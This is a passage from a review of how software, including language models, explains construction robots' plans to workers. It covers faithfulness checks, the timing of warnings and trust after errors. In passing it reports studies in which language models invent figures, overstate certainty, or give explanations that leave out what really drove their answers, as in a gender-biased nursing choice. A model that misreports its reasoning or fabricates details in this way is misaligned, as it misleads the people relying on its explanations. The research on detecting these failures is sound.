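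Ratings can also be unrelated to understanding. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 50 lay readers summaries of medical research and tested their understanding. The correlation between readers' ratings of a summary and their test scores was at most 0.08 in either direction. Readers scored somewhat higher after questioning a chatbot and reading a summary based on their questions (9.83) than after reading an expert's summary (9.03). The chatbot condition always came last and the texts differed in length and style, so tailoring may not have caused the gain. In a separate comparison of five language models, including information about the reader in the prompt made the added explanations less factual. For GPT-5.2, the share of claims that an automatic check confirmed dropped from 64% to 51% when the prompt contained a structured profile.

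An adaptation can also improve understanding without reliably affecting acceptance. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) showed 122 people recommendations for films, concerts and similar outings, each with six explanatory sentences. Only the order of the sentences varied. One fixed rule started with the topics that a person had stressed in earlier written answers. Under this rule, people answered 86.5% of questions about the text correctly, compared with 63.9% when the order came from everyone else's answers. They answered after the text had disappeared, so the scores partly reflect memory. The rule had no reliable effect on whether people accepted the recommendation, so a system that learned from acceptance alone would have had no basis for choosing the better order. However, people in this study were accepting an outing, whereas COMPASS counts acceptances of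 the explanation itself.

### Simpler rules and letting people choose

A lookup table based on the reader's profile and the time of day would reproduce the choices at t0, t1 and t3 in the construction example. For t2 it would also need a running count of acceptances. The table would require no sensors, and a site manager could read and correct its rules. COMPASS might do better when several uncertain estimates conflict, for example when a reader understands the plan well but is very tired. Vázquez and colleagues haven't compared COMPASS with such a table.

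Simple rules do well in other experiments. Silva and colleagues found no significant difference between their balanced rule and always using sentences, but they divided the 60 participants among four comparisons, so they could have missed a modest difference. Munduku and Negre also gave a small language model, Mistral-7B, the same personal profile and the text of each recommendation, and let it order the sentences. People who read the model's versions answered 73.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 86.5% for the fixed rule. A stronger model might have done better.

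The style may also matter less than COMPASS's twelve combinations imply. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) found that neither text nor text with graphics significantly improved people's understanding of group recommendations, compared with no explanation. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a randomised experiment comparing pictures, rules and sentences with no explanation, found that having an explanation mattered but its format did not. In a survey of 58 software users, *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025) found that people preferred short texts with a moderate amount of detail, and that their knowledge of an app was unrelated to how much detail they wanted. None of these studies involved robots or building sites, but they give some support to a single, short default for everyone.

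Readers could then ask for more detail if they wanted it, so nobody would have to estimate how attentive they were. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of software that advises shoppers, proposes starting with one sentence and letting people expand it, much as *Towards A Robot Explanation System* does for robots. On the construction site, the opening sentence might be "r1 will do the pipes in room D and may stop and start again." The cost manager could expand it to see the comparison with h1, and the engineer to see the success rates and retry limits.

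Vázquez and colleagues object that stating preferences takes effort and that people do so inconsistently. However, their study asked participants for only three selections, which software could remember until the person changed them. The stronger objection is that people may choose what they like over what helps them, as the drivers did. That is a reason to let workers choose only the parts of an explanation that can safely vary. A worker can reasonably choose between a list and a paragraph, but every version should include the warning that r1 may start again.

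## Keeping the explanation true to the plan

A designer can instruct a language model to keep the warning that r1 may start again, but the model may still drop or soften it. A faithful explanation states the reasons and figures that determined the plan. Tailoring makes faithfulness harder to guarantee because each new version can contain new mistakes. COMPASS can describe one plan in 36 ways, with twelve styles for each of three profiles, and people on a building site will not check them all.

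### How one sentence goes wrong

Suppose the engineer's text contains the sentence "r1 does the plumbing in rooms D and E, with up to two retries in each room, and the mission's chance of success is at least 95%." A language model might rewrite it for a non-expert as "r1 will have the pipes in rooms D and E finished today."

The new sentence is easier to read, but it changes "at least 95%" to "will". The 95% also applied to all seven jobs, not just the pipes. The new sentence omits the retries and adds "today", which the plan doesn't support because its durations have no units.

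If a plan only just met the 95% requirement, the chance of at least one failure in twenty missions would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The example plan has a 99.97% chance of success if attempts are independent, so a manager who reads "will" is not badly misled. But the plan is that reliable only because r1 can try again. The chance that r1 finishes both rooms without a retry is 0.95², or about 90%, so a worker who reads "will" does not learn that r1 has about a 10% chance of needing one.

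The word "will" is harmless if it only means that the job is assigned to r1, but it is a problem if it promises a result. A better version for the worker would be: "The plan is for r1 to do the pipes in rooms D and E. It may stop and start again, so keep clear until it has left the room." This version leaves out the probability, which is safer than turning it into a promise if the reader doesn't need a figure.

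Language models often change how certain a sentence sounds when they rewrite it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used another model to judge whether the certainty had changed. The certainty changed in 44% to 75% of scientific findings rewritten as news, and in 13% to 27% of radiology sentences simplified for patients. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Instructions in the prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The judgements are somewhat subjective, since the 129 people who checked a sample agreed only weakly with each other. Some of the models were small, and larger ones may do better.

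The changes can accumulate. One Claude model made 20% of the radiology sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Something similar could happen on a site if software shortens the engineer's text for the supervisor and then simplifies the supervisor's text for the crew. Writing each version directly from the plan would be safer.

A language model may also invent a reason because it never received the real one. Vázquez and colleagues treat the planner as a black box, so the model gets the site description and the finished plans but no record of why the planner chose one assignment over another. The model might write that r1 got the plumbing because robots are more precise. The scenario mentions precision for the foundations and the finishing work, but the planner's figures don't include it.

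Shortening a text also tends to remove conditions. "r1 stops when someone comes close" leaves out how close the person must be and that the robot must first detect them. An engineer may read this as shorthand, while a worker may take it as a guarantee. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpreted unqualified general statements differently. Readers may not notice what is missing because the shorter text is more pleasant to read. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements, although replacing technical terms with general ones could make it less precise.

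An explanation can also become false after someone has read it. If all three of r1's attempts at a pipe fail and the planner gives the job to h1, every message that names r1 for that job is out of date. COMPASS can write a new explanation for the new plan, but this doesn't withdraw the message a supervisor has already read.

Finally, two people may receive conflicting explanations. Suppose the supervisor reads that room D will be free after 40 time units, while the worker reads that she must keep out until r1 has left. If r1's first attempt fails, the supervisor's crew will arrive during the second.

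### Answering from the decision trace

Software is less likely to invent a reason if it has stored the real one. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*, propose that a construction robot keep a decision trace, a record of its situation, its action and the safety constraints active at the time:

D_t = {S_t, u_t, C_t}

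Here u_t is the action at time t, such as continuing, slowing down or stopping, and C_t is the set of active constraints. The state S_t consists of the people nearby, the robot's condition, the surroundings, and the safety parameters P, such as the minimum distance from a worker.

In their example, a robot is carrying steel beams across a site. A forklift blocks its view while a worker is behind stacked materials. The robot's visibility confidence, a measure of how reliably it can sense its surroundings, falls to 0.52. The minimum is 0.6, so a constraint becomes active and the robot slows down. The worker can then ask three kinds of question:

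- **Why did you slow down?** The software looks up C_t and answers that visibility confidence fell below the minimum.
- **Why didn't you carry on?** It tests that action against P and names the limit that the action would break.
- **What if the forklift moves?** It creates a hypothetical state, works out the constraints again with the same P, and checks whether another action becomes possible.

Because P stays fixed, a worker can't loosen the robot's safety limit by talking to it. But the answer to a what-if question is only a forecast, because the trace contains the confidence the robot measured, 0.52, not the confidence it will have once the forklift has gone.

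Xu and colleagues' sample dialogue conflicts with their safety rules. When a worker offers to guide the robot past the forklift by hand, the robot replies that it can follow if the worker stays within one metre of its right side. Elsewhere in the paper, the robot stops because a worker has come within 1.5 metres. One metre is inside that zone, and Xu and colleagues allow an alternative action only if it satisfies every constraint, so the robot should have declined.

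A real robot could have a separate, certified distance for manual guidance, and 1.5 metres is only an example value. But the paper defines no such exception and describes the safety parameters as unchanged. It mentions an order of priority for conflicting constraints but doesn't give it. It is also inconsistent about low visibility, which makes the robot pause in one passage and slow down in another. A worker who followed the sample reply would walk into the stop zone. To prevent this, software should take every distance in an answer directly from P and reject any answer that breaks a constraint.

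Xu and colleagues demonstrated the method with a rule-based prototype and a simulated trace, and did not test it with users. The trace covers only the robot's safety actions. To explain why r1 is doing the plumbing, the planner would have to store its own record, including the version of the site description it used and the costs of the alternatives it compared.

### Letting the planner work out the reasons

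A planner can also compute the explanation itself and leave only the wording to a language model. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, do this for cases where no plan can achieve everything people want. Their method uses two kinds of set:

- A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although some plan can achieve any smaller selection from it.
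- A minimal correction set is a set of goals that makes the rest achievable if people give it up, where giving up only part of it would not be enough.

Suppose the supervisor wants four things this morning: r1 fits the pipes in room D, a crew plasters room D, the water stays on, and r3 finishes room I. To fit the pipes, r1 needs the room to itself and the water off. The minimal unsolvable subsets are {pipes, plastering} and {pipes, water}. The minimal correction sets are {pipes} and {plastering, water}, because the supervisor must give up either the pipes or both goals that conflict with them. Finishing room I is in none of these sets, so an explanation can leave it out.

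The unsolvable subsets explain why r1 can't do the pipes this morning, and the correction sets show how it could. A language model might shorten the first explanation to "because the plasterers are in room D". That is true, but a supervisor who moves the plasterers will find that r1 still can't start, because the water is on. Fouilhé and colleagues let the language model select and summarise reasons, so its answer may be true but leave out a reason the supervisor needs.

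A small error in the notation can change its meaning. In the paper's example, a parent can't both cook dinner and take the children to a match. The two goals should form one unsolvable subset, but the paper prints them as two separate subsets. Under the paper's definition, this would mean the parent can do neither.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the approach on 131 lay people, who had 15 minutes to choose activities for a family's afternoon. The task had 19 goals with different point values and 224 conflicts between those goals. One group of 65 chose questions from a fixed list and got answers made from templates. The other 66 could type questions or pick suggested ones. Language models translated their questions for the planning software and put its answers into words.

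The language-model group scored an average of 20.8 points out of 27 and the template group 20.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Based on the reported spread of scores, a rough 95% range for the true difference runs from 1.2 points in favour of the templates to 1.8 in favour of the language models. But people found the language-model version significantly more helpful and asked half as many questions.

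The researchers also checked 100 of the typed or selected questions, and the software had interpreted 91 correctly. In some of the other nine, the language model answered from the earlier conversation when it should have requested a new explanation from the planning software. When the interface passes on a question, it shows people how it interpreted the question, so they have a chance to catch a mistake. The study did not measure whether the final wording was correct.

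These results support using templates for answers that affect safety. A template can't turn "at least 95%" into "will" unless somebody writes it that way, and people who were given template answers performed about as well. A language model could still interpret the questions.

### A separate explainer for each part of the robot

A robot's behaviour depends on several programs, and a language model that receives all their records may pick the wrong cause. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each part of a robot its own explainer. If a part has failed, a selector uses that part's explainer to answer. Otherwise, the selector uses a language model to choose an explainer that suits the question.

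The researchers tested HEXAR on a home robot with programs for planning, navigation, speech, asking people for help and recommending pizzas. The explainers used different methods, such as a template for speech and, for asking for help, a causal model, which can be used to work out what would have happened under other conditions. The researchers compared HEXAR with a single language model that received all the records, and with a version of HEXAR that ran every explainer and merged the answers. Each of the three produced 180 explanations.

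| Method | Found the main cause | Included a false fact | Found the cause with no false facts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| Single language model | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |
| All explainers merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |

The merged version usually found the cause but added mistakes. When the robot couldn't move because it was charging, the merged explanation gave that reason but also wrongly said the plan was faulty. Many of these mistakes came from the planning explainer, a language model that reported problems with the plan that didn't exist.

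HEXAR avoided these mistakes largely by consulting the planning explainer only when it was needed. That is less reassuring for a construction planner, because many questions will be about the plan. Love and colleagues report that the single language model was competitive with HEXAR on planning and navigation, and did worst on the robot's requests for help. The selector chose correctly 179 times out of 180, but the tests suited it because each situation had one relevant part of the robot. On a site, r1 might be late because a blocked route delayed it and the planner then changed its tasks, so fully explaining the delay would need two explainers.

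Three of the researchers judged the explanations themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. There was no user study.

### How faithful the explanations are

Much of the research on faithfulness concerns language models that explain their own answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed the facts in a question one at a time, measured how much the model's answer changed, and compared this effect with how often the model's explanations mentioned each fact. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose a woman over a man for a nursing job in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman in 70% of trials, but its explanations never mentioned gender.

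Matton and colleagues defined faithfulness as the correlation between a fact's real effect on a model's answers and how often the model's explanations cited it, so a perfect score is 1. Three models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 0.56 and 0.75 on questions about social bias, and between 0.30 and 0.50 on medical exam questions. GPT-3.5 scored higher than the more advanced GPT-4o on both tests. Each test used only 30 questions, so the scores are imprecise.

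A later study suggests the opposite about model size. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer to it would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The two studies' tests measure different things, however. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect measures, and their conclusions vary between tasks and models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model may explain the same input differently from one run to the next, so a single test isn't conclusive.

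An explanation of a construction plan should be easier to check, because the planner made the decision and software can store its inputs and results. Ho, Adang and colleagues studied this in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026), using a simulated rover modelled on a NASA mission. A planner chose the drilling sites and the route. A language model answered questions about the plan and could run the planner again under different conditions. The researchers asked each of 115 questions four times. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

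| What the language model had | Faithful |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 26.7% |
| The question and instructions | 56.1% |
| Instructions and tools for running the planner | 72.6% |
| Instructions, tools, mission documents, planner code and data | 90.9% |

Access to the planner and its records clearly helps, but GPT-5.4's faithfulness score of 90.9% is less impressive than it looks. Ho and colleagues describe the score in one place as the share of claims that the evidence supports, and in another as the share of faithful responses. If it is the share of claims, and errors are independent, a text with five claims would be entirely correct only about 62% of the time. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged faithfulness. On 50 responses that the researchers also labelled by hand, its judgments matched theirs 87.8% of the time, so it disagreed with people more often (12.2%) than it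 found GPT-5.4 unfaithful (9.1%).

Opus 4.8 scored only 65.3% when it wrote the answers, but that score is unreliable because the judge was GPT-5.4, whose agreement with people was no better than chance. Opus did invent some details. When asked how much spare time the rover had, it added that the third drilling segment contributed 1.4 hours, a figure no tool had supplied. Ho and colleagues noticed that Opus's longer answers often mixed correct facts with fabricated ones. COMPASS's "long and detailed" style could have the same risk.

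The assistant was consistent when it looked up a fact or ran the planner again, but inconsistent on "how" and "why" questions, which matter most for explanation. When asked how the planner weighs ice against uncertainty, it sometimes gave the right formula and sometimes wrongly called uncertainty a tiebreaker. The unfaithful answers concerned features that were in the planner but not explained in the documents the assistant could retrieve. A construction company could reduce this problem by writing down, in plain language, every rule its planner uses.

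### Checking each claim against the plan

Software can also check the finished text before anyone reads it. It splits the text into single claims, translates each into the planner's format, and looks for a match in the current plan. For the faulty sentence about the pipes, the result would be:

| Claim | What is in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| r1 does the pipes in D and E | r1 has the plumbing in D and E | Supported |
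| The pipes will be finished | The mission has at least a 95% chance of success | Too certain |
| They will be finished today | No clock times | Unsupported |
| No mention of retries | Up to two retries in each room | Missing |

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares two planning descriptions by breaking both into facts and dividing the number they share by the number that appear in either. This works for two complete descriptions, but it would penalise short explanations. An explanation that gives a worker two true facts from a plan with forty would score 0.05.

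A better test for an explanation has two parts. Let A be the facts in the plan and its records, T the facts in the text, and N the facts that this reader must have. The text passes if

N ⊆ T ⊆ A

This means the text contains everything the reader needs and nothing the plan doesn't support. The worker's N and the supervisor's N both include the possible restart. If both texts pass the test against the same version of the plan, they can't contradict each other. When the plan changes, the software can rerun the test on messages already sent and identify who needs a correction.

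The weak point is translating the claims, which usually needs a language model. According to the 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, language models that translated text into a standard planning format on one benchmark usually got the syntax right but captured the meaning correctly in only 25% to 34% of cases. Translating one claim is easier than translating a whole problem, but a checker will still make mistakes.

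The certainty of an explanation needs a separate check, because "r1 will finish" and "r1 will probably finish" may produce the same planning fact. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty for judging summaries, such as whether the summary leaves out words like "may" or presents something uncertain as definite. Another language model could check each explanation against these questions.

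For distances, stops and exclusion zones, it is safer to use fixed wording than to let the language model choose the words. The model can leave a placeholder, and the software can replace it with a sentence that the safety manager has approved, such as "Stay at least 1.5 metres from r1, even when it is standing still." The number comes from the safety parameters, and a character-by-character comparison shows whether the sentence has changed. The manager can approve translations in the same way.

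Always choosing the most probable next word makes a language model's output more repeatable, but it is not a substitute for fixed wording. Belem and colleagues found that models run this way distorted certainty more often, mainly by raising it. If a text fails a check, the software can send a template instead.

### When the plan is wrong about the site

A text can pass all these tests and still be false, because the checker compares it only with the plan's description of the site. If nobody has recorded that the corridor from B to D has reopened, the checker will accept the sentence "The corridor is closed".

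The planner can reveal some errors in that description. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* describes a typical case in which a missing fact leaves no possible move, so the planner fails and its feedback helps locate the gap. But if a corridor is wrongly listed as closed, the planner may only produce a longer route, without failing. Automatic repairs can also be risky. If nobody on a site can do the finishing work, software could make the problem solvable by crediting r2 with a skill it doesn't have.

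Observations during the work can catch other errors. *As Expected?* (2026) describes a method in which a language model generates a description of an action's expected effect, and the software interrupts the plan if the observed result doesn't match. The paper notes that an action can succeed without having the expected effect. For example, r1 could complete every movement needed to fit a pipe and still leave a leak. Until someone has tested the joint, the explanation should state that r1 has completed the fitting steps, not that the plumbing works.

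Explanations can also give the source and age of a fact. "At 7:00, the site file listed the corridor as closed" remains true after the corridor reopens, and a supervisor who walked through it at noon can tell that her information is newer.

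## When and how to explain during work

An explanation can be true and suit its audience but still arrive at the wrong moment. Listening and reading take time and attention, so a message's timing and channel, as well as its content, can burden workers.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) distinguishes explanations that come before, during and after the event they explain. A building site needs a finer division, because a morning briefing and a warning two seconds before r1 moves both come before the event but have little else in common.

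| Occasion | Time available | What fits | Example for r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing before the shift | Minutes | The plan, its main reasons, and what each signal means | r1 will do the pipes in room D and may stop and start again |
| Notice before a robot moves | Seconds | What to do | "Step back" |
| Answer during a stop | Up to a minute | The cause, and what happens next | The pipe didn't fit, and r1 will try again |
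| Review afterwards | As long as people need | The full sequence, with figures and alternatives | Why r1 needed three attempts, and whether to change the retry limit |

Workers should hear most of the reasons for a plan in the briefing, when they can ask questions away from the machines. But the plan may change by the afternoon, so the briefing should concentrate on what will stay true. For example, workers should learn in the morning that a machine may restart, but they can learn the exact order of rooms later.

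During a stop, either the operator has to hold r1 still while the worker gets her answer, or the answer has to start with a warning that r1 may move.

In the review, the engineer and the safety manager can go through the decision trace and correct the site description. They can also ask the crew which messages they missed and which they didn't need.

### The warning first, the reason later

In *Timing the Message*, Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025) assume that each spoken word takes about 0.3 seconds. They describe a message by its topic, its length, and the word at which the listener knows what to do. They then allow the listener two words' time, or 0.6 seconds, to react.

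Compare two warnings:

- "r1 is about to reverse because its route through the corridor is closed, so step back."
- "Step back, r1 is reversing because the corridor is closed."

The instruction ends at word 16 of the first warning and word 2 of the second. A worker would start to move after (16 + 2) × 0.3 = 5.4 seconds with the first warning and (2 + 2) × 0.3 = 1.2 seconds with the second. A robot reversing at one metre a second would travel 4.2 metres in the extra time.

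Hsu and colleagues trained software to choose and time such messages in simulations of landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway. Software that treated messages as instantaneous succeeded in 22% of landings and 28% of drives. Allowing for speaking time raised these rates to 94% and 87%, and also allowing for reaction time raised them to 97% and 93%. The listeners were simulated too, and a language model estimated how soon a person would understand each message.

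When the simulated pilots took 0.9 seconds or more to react, at most 11% of landings succeeded, even if the software had trained with that delay. If the same is true on a site, better wording can't protect a tired worker who reacts late, so the robot has to slow down or stop.

A command with no explanation also has risks. Hsu and colleagues point out that a driver who hears only "Slow down!" may brake too hard and be hit from behind. On a construction site, someone who hears only "Step back" might step into the path of another machine, so a warning should give a safe direction if there is time. The reason can follow once r1 has passed.

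### Explaining what would surprise someone

If a robot announced every movement, people would soon stop listening. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, propose a rule for choosing which actions to explain. Such a robot's software separately records what the robot takes to be true (beliefs), its goals (desires) and the plans it is carrying out (intentions). For each action, Wang and colleagues add a list of the actions a person would expect next. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and the software adds it to the list.

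A plumber might expect r1 to leave the room after attempting a pipe, but not to try again. Under this rule, r1 would explain only its first retry. That works for someone who heard the explanation, but not for someone who arrived later. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a separate list for each user, which would help if the software could identify who was present. On a site, r1 should apply the rule only to the reason and give the warning every time.

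In a survey of 33 people from academic institutions about a kitchen robot, the odds that a person wanted an explanation more than tripled with each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale. People rated explanations most useful when they gave only the circumstances that mattered to the decision (4.4 out of 5). A long account of the robot's beliefs scored 3.9, and the goal alone scored 1.6. The participants read about the robot's actions, so the survey can't show whether they would have wanted to listen to explanations while working.

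### Weighing the benefit against the delay

Even a surprising action may not be worth explaining. *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu et al., 2020) considers an operator who supervises an automated system and can override it. An explanation may help the operator judge the system's decision, but it delays action and may lead to a bad judgement. The method describes each explanation by its content, effect and cost, and calculates whether giving it would improve the overall result. *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li et al., 2022) evaluates the method on an industrial control system.

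For example, suppose that when r1 stops, the operator has to decide whether to take over, and decides correctly 70% of the time without an explanation and 90% with one. If a wrong decision wastes 60 seconds, the explanation saves 0.2 × 60 = 12 seconds on average. It is worth giving if it takes 8 seconds to read, but not if it takes 15. If r1 is moving towards someone, even a short delay may be too dangerous.

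The hard part is estimating the benefit for a particular person. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, estimate it from two differences between what the person expects and what the software recommends. D is the difference in expected reward, and T is the difference in route, with places close to the person counting more. The value V of an explanation is the largest of three numbers:

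αD, βT, γD + κT

The designer sets the weights α, β, γ and κ, and the software explains only if V is greater than the cost of interrupting.

Ten graduate students in robotics and related fields watched videos of a treasure hunt in which drones recommended routes. They rated the usefulness of explanations chosen by this rule at 4.2 out of 5. The same number of explanations given at fixed intervals scored 2.7, and explanations on every turn scored 2.3. The timing therefore mattered as well as the number, at least to people watching a video.

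The software assumed that each player still believed the last recommendation they received. This assumption is reasonable in a single-player game, but a worker may have missed the last message or heard something different from a colleague.

In a second experiment, 91 people played the game themselves. When an explanation appeared, people who got a sentence about the new route's likely result took 1.7 seconds per move, while those who saw the changed probabilities on a map took 2.9 seconds. The sentence group also followed the drones' advice more often and, because that advice was usually good, found more treasure. But the sentence gives people less to check, so an operator who has to decide whether to override a robot might need the map, even though it takes longer.

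### Spreading an explanation over the plan

Some explanations are too long to give all at once. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) adapts model reconciliation by dividing the corrections among the steps of the plan. The software finds the first step that the person wouldn't expect, gives the missing facts just before that step, and repeats this until the end of the plan.

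Consider again r1's detour to the charger in B. Suppose a worker doesn't know about the low battery, the curing floor in G or the closed corridor from B to D. If she learns only about the battery before the first move, going to B will look sensible, because charging there and taking the corridor would take two moves, the same as charging in G. But when she later hears that the corridor is closed, she will think r1 should have gone to G.

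The strictest version of the method prevents this by choosing early facts that later ones won't undermine. It would mention the battery and the floor before r1 leaves F, and the corridor before r1 leaves B. Another version explains only the next action, assuming that busy people don't reconsider earlier actions.

The researchers tested three versions online with people who supervised a simulated Mars rover while solving puzzles. Participants marked which of the rover's 30 actions were questionable. The researchers had inserted two random actions among the 30. Of 150 responses, 94 were valid.

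| Explanation | Actions judged correctly | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 80% | 7.3 |
| Split at random over the plan | 75% | 8.8 |
| Spread by the three versions | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |

People also reported a significantly lower workload when the method spread out their explanations. Splitting explanations at random did worse than giving a single explanation, so the benefit came from giving each fact at the right step, not just from shorter messages.

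The result is less clear for oversight. If the percentages are shares of all 30 actions, people caught about 1.5 of the two inserted actions with the spread explanations and 1.6 to 1.7 with the others. The gain came from fewer false alarms, and the experiment doesn't show that people became better at noticing real faults.

The order of facts matters even within one message. A supervisor who hears that r1 is charged and the corridor is clear, and only then that room D is locked, has to plan twice. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) orders facts to keep changes to the listener's expected plan as small as possible along the way. One of its measures squares each change in the plan's cost, so two changes of 10 units score 10² + 10² = 200 and a single change of 20 scores 400. Zhang and Zakershahrak left testing with human participants for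 later work.

### What messages cost in attention

*AI-Driven Assistant for Worker Safety in Future Construction* provides the most direct evidence from construction. 105 students with a construction background laid bricks in mixed reality, which combines real and virtual objects, while drones flew nearby. They worked with and without an AI assistant that gave information through sound and images. With the assistant, they noticed approaching drones significantly sooner but laid bricks less productively, probably because they looked at the drones more. Losing some output may be acceptable if it makes workers safer, but the reported results cover awareness, not accidents.

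A simulated rescue task gave a more favourable result. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) had 72 people search for victims with a virtual robot, which had four versions. The silent version communicated only to ask for help. The transparent one reported what it was doing, and the explaining one also gave its reasons. The adaptive one gave most reasons only once and sent fewer messages when time was short. Each person did one task in which they depended little on the robot and one in which they depended on it a lot.

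| Robot | Workload out of 100 (low / high dependence) | Questions about the robot answered correctly (low / high dependence) |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 39 / 45 | 18% / 56% |
| Transparent | 35 / 39 | 42% / 59% |
| Explaining | 30 / 37 | 47% / 71% |
| Adaptive | 34 / 37 | 44% / 69% |

Verhagen and colleagues found no evidence that explanations added to the workload. Each robot had only 18 partners, so a small increase is possible, but the average workload was lower with explanations. All three communicating robots improved awareness when dependence was low, but only the explaining robot did significantly better than the silent one when dependence was high. The robot's communication style had no significant effect on the team's performance.

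Schlafly, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative robots can augment human cognition in regret-sensitive tasks*, studied communication from people to robots. Twenty-five experienced gamers collected treasure in a virtual city while three robots looked out for enemies. Giving the three robots their own paths took 12 actions, while marking an area for all of them to search took only 3. The fewer instructions players had to give, the better they chose their routes and, judging by their heart rate, the more mental capacity they seemed to have. But fully autonomous robots didn't improve the final score over having no robots. Only robots that combined their own choices with the player's did. The experiment varied the robots' autonomy, not their explanations, but it suggests that asking a robot a question should take very few steps.

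These results can differ because the messages served different purposes. The rescue robot's messages concerned a shared task and saved people from having to find out what the robot was doing. The bricklayers' assistant drew their attention away from the wall. In a related bricklaying experiment, workers who had to cooperate with a drone became frustrated and confused trying to interpret its messages.

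The studies also measured drawbacks differently. Verhagen and colleagues asked people how hard they had worked. The bricklayers' output fell even though they said the assistant distracted them little, so a questionnaire can miss a drawback.

When to explain also depends on how busy people are. Schlafly and colleagues note that extra mental work can help someone with an easy task but harms someone near their limit. A worker waiting for a delivery might welcome an explanation that would be dangerous while she is guiding a steel beam.

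### Sound, light and screens on a site

Augmented reality (AR) glasses, which add images to the wearer's view, seem to let people get information without looking down. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a phone that showed the same information. Thirty people moved through a cluttered room while a robot dog scouted ahead, and the researchers paused the task three times to ask questions. At the first pause, 13 of the 15 people with AR glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones.

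AR gave no reliable advantage in understanding or predicting the robot's movements. It also did not help people notice other hazards, such as a remote-control car that crossed their path. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people with AR, although they looked less at the map, looked more at the virtual arrows and markers than at the room itself. Each group had 15 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

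AR may help a worker locate robot r1 behind a wall without helping them notice a forklift. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) describes a warehouse system whose AR-equipped safety vests showed workers where hidden robots were and made the workers feel safer. That feeling could be misleading if their attention to other hazards didn't improve.

The next table is based on how each channel works, and a site would have to test the options in its own noise and light.

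| Channel | Useful for | Problems on a site |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | A short instruction when the eyes are busy | Noise, hearing protection, language |
| Horn or tone | Getting attention | Noise, hearing protection, similar sounds from other machines |
| Light on the robot | Showing that it is about to move | Sunlight, dust, people facing away |
| Projection on the floor | Showing where it will go | Sunlight, rubble, wet or uneven ground |
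| Phone or tablet | Reasons and questions | Gloves, glare, eyes on the screen |
| AR glasses | Showing a hidden robot | Fit under a helmet, dust, images that hold the gaze |

Using two channels at once doesn't help if people miss both for the same reason. Someone grinding steel in ear defenders with her back to r1 will probably miss both the horn and the light.

Spoken warnings take longer when a crew speaks several languages. "Step back, r1 is reversing" takes about 1.5 seconds to say. If r1 repeats it in three languages at the same speed, the last group waits 3 seconds before it hears a word it understands. A horn and a flashing light warn everyone at once, if the briefing has taught them what the signals mean. Each worker can then read the reason in their own language.

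Workers who share little language with the supervisor have difficulty repeating the plan back at the briefing. They can instead point on a floor plan to where r1 will go and where they will wait, which makes mistakes easy to see.

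## How people respond to wrong or overconfident explanations

A worker can understand a message and still be misled because it is false. Suppose her tablet shows that robot r1 has finished in room D. If she can see r1 holding a pipe, she will probably notice the mistake and trust the next message less. If she is in the corridor and can't see the robot, she may walk in. Experiments have found that people rate a system lower for mistakes they can see, but often go along with mistakes they can't check.

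### After a robot makes a mistake

The research closest to construction sites examines robots' mistakes rather than mistakes in software's explanations of what robots do. In *The Importance of Situational Awareness in Future Construction Work*, Chang, Borowiak and Hasanzadeh had 36 students lay bricks in virtual reality with a lifting robot while drones flew nearby. The experiment had three sessions of about seven minutes each. The first was uneventful. In the second, one drone hit the participant and another hit a co-worker. In the third, participants could earn extra money by laying 25 blocks in time.

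Average trust in the drones was 3.72 out of 5 at the start, 4.17 after the first session, 3.16 after the accidents and 3.96 after the session with time pressure. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the drones 26.7 times on average in the first session and 12.3 times in the third. The total time they spent looking fell from 8.2 to 2.9 seconds.

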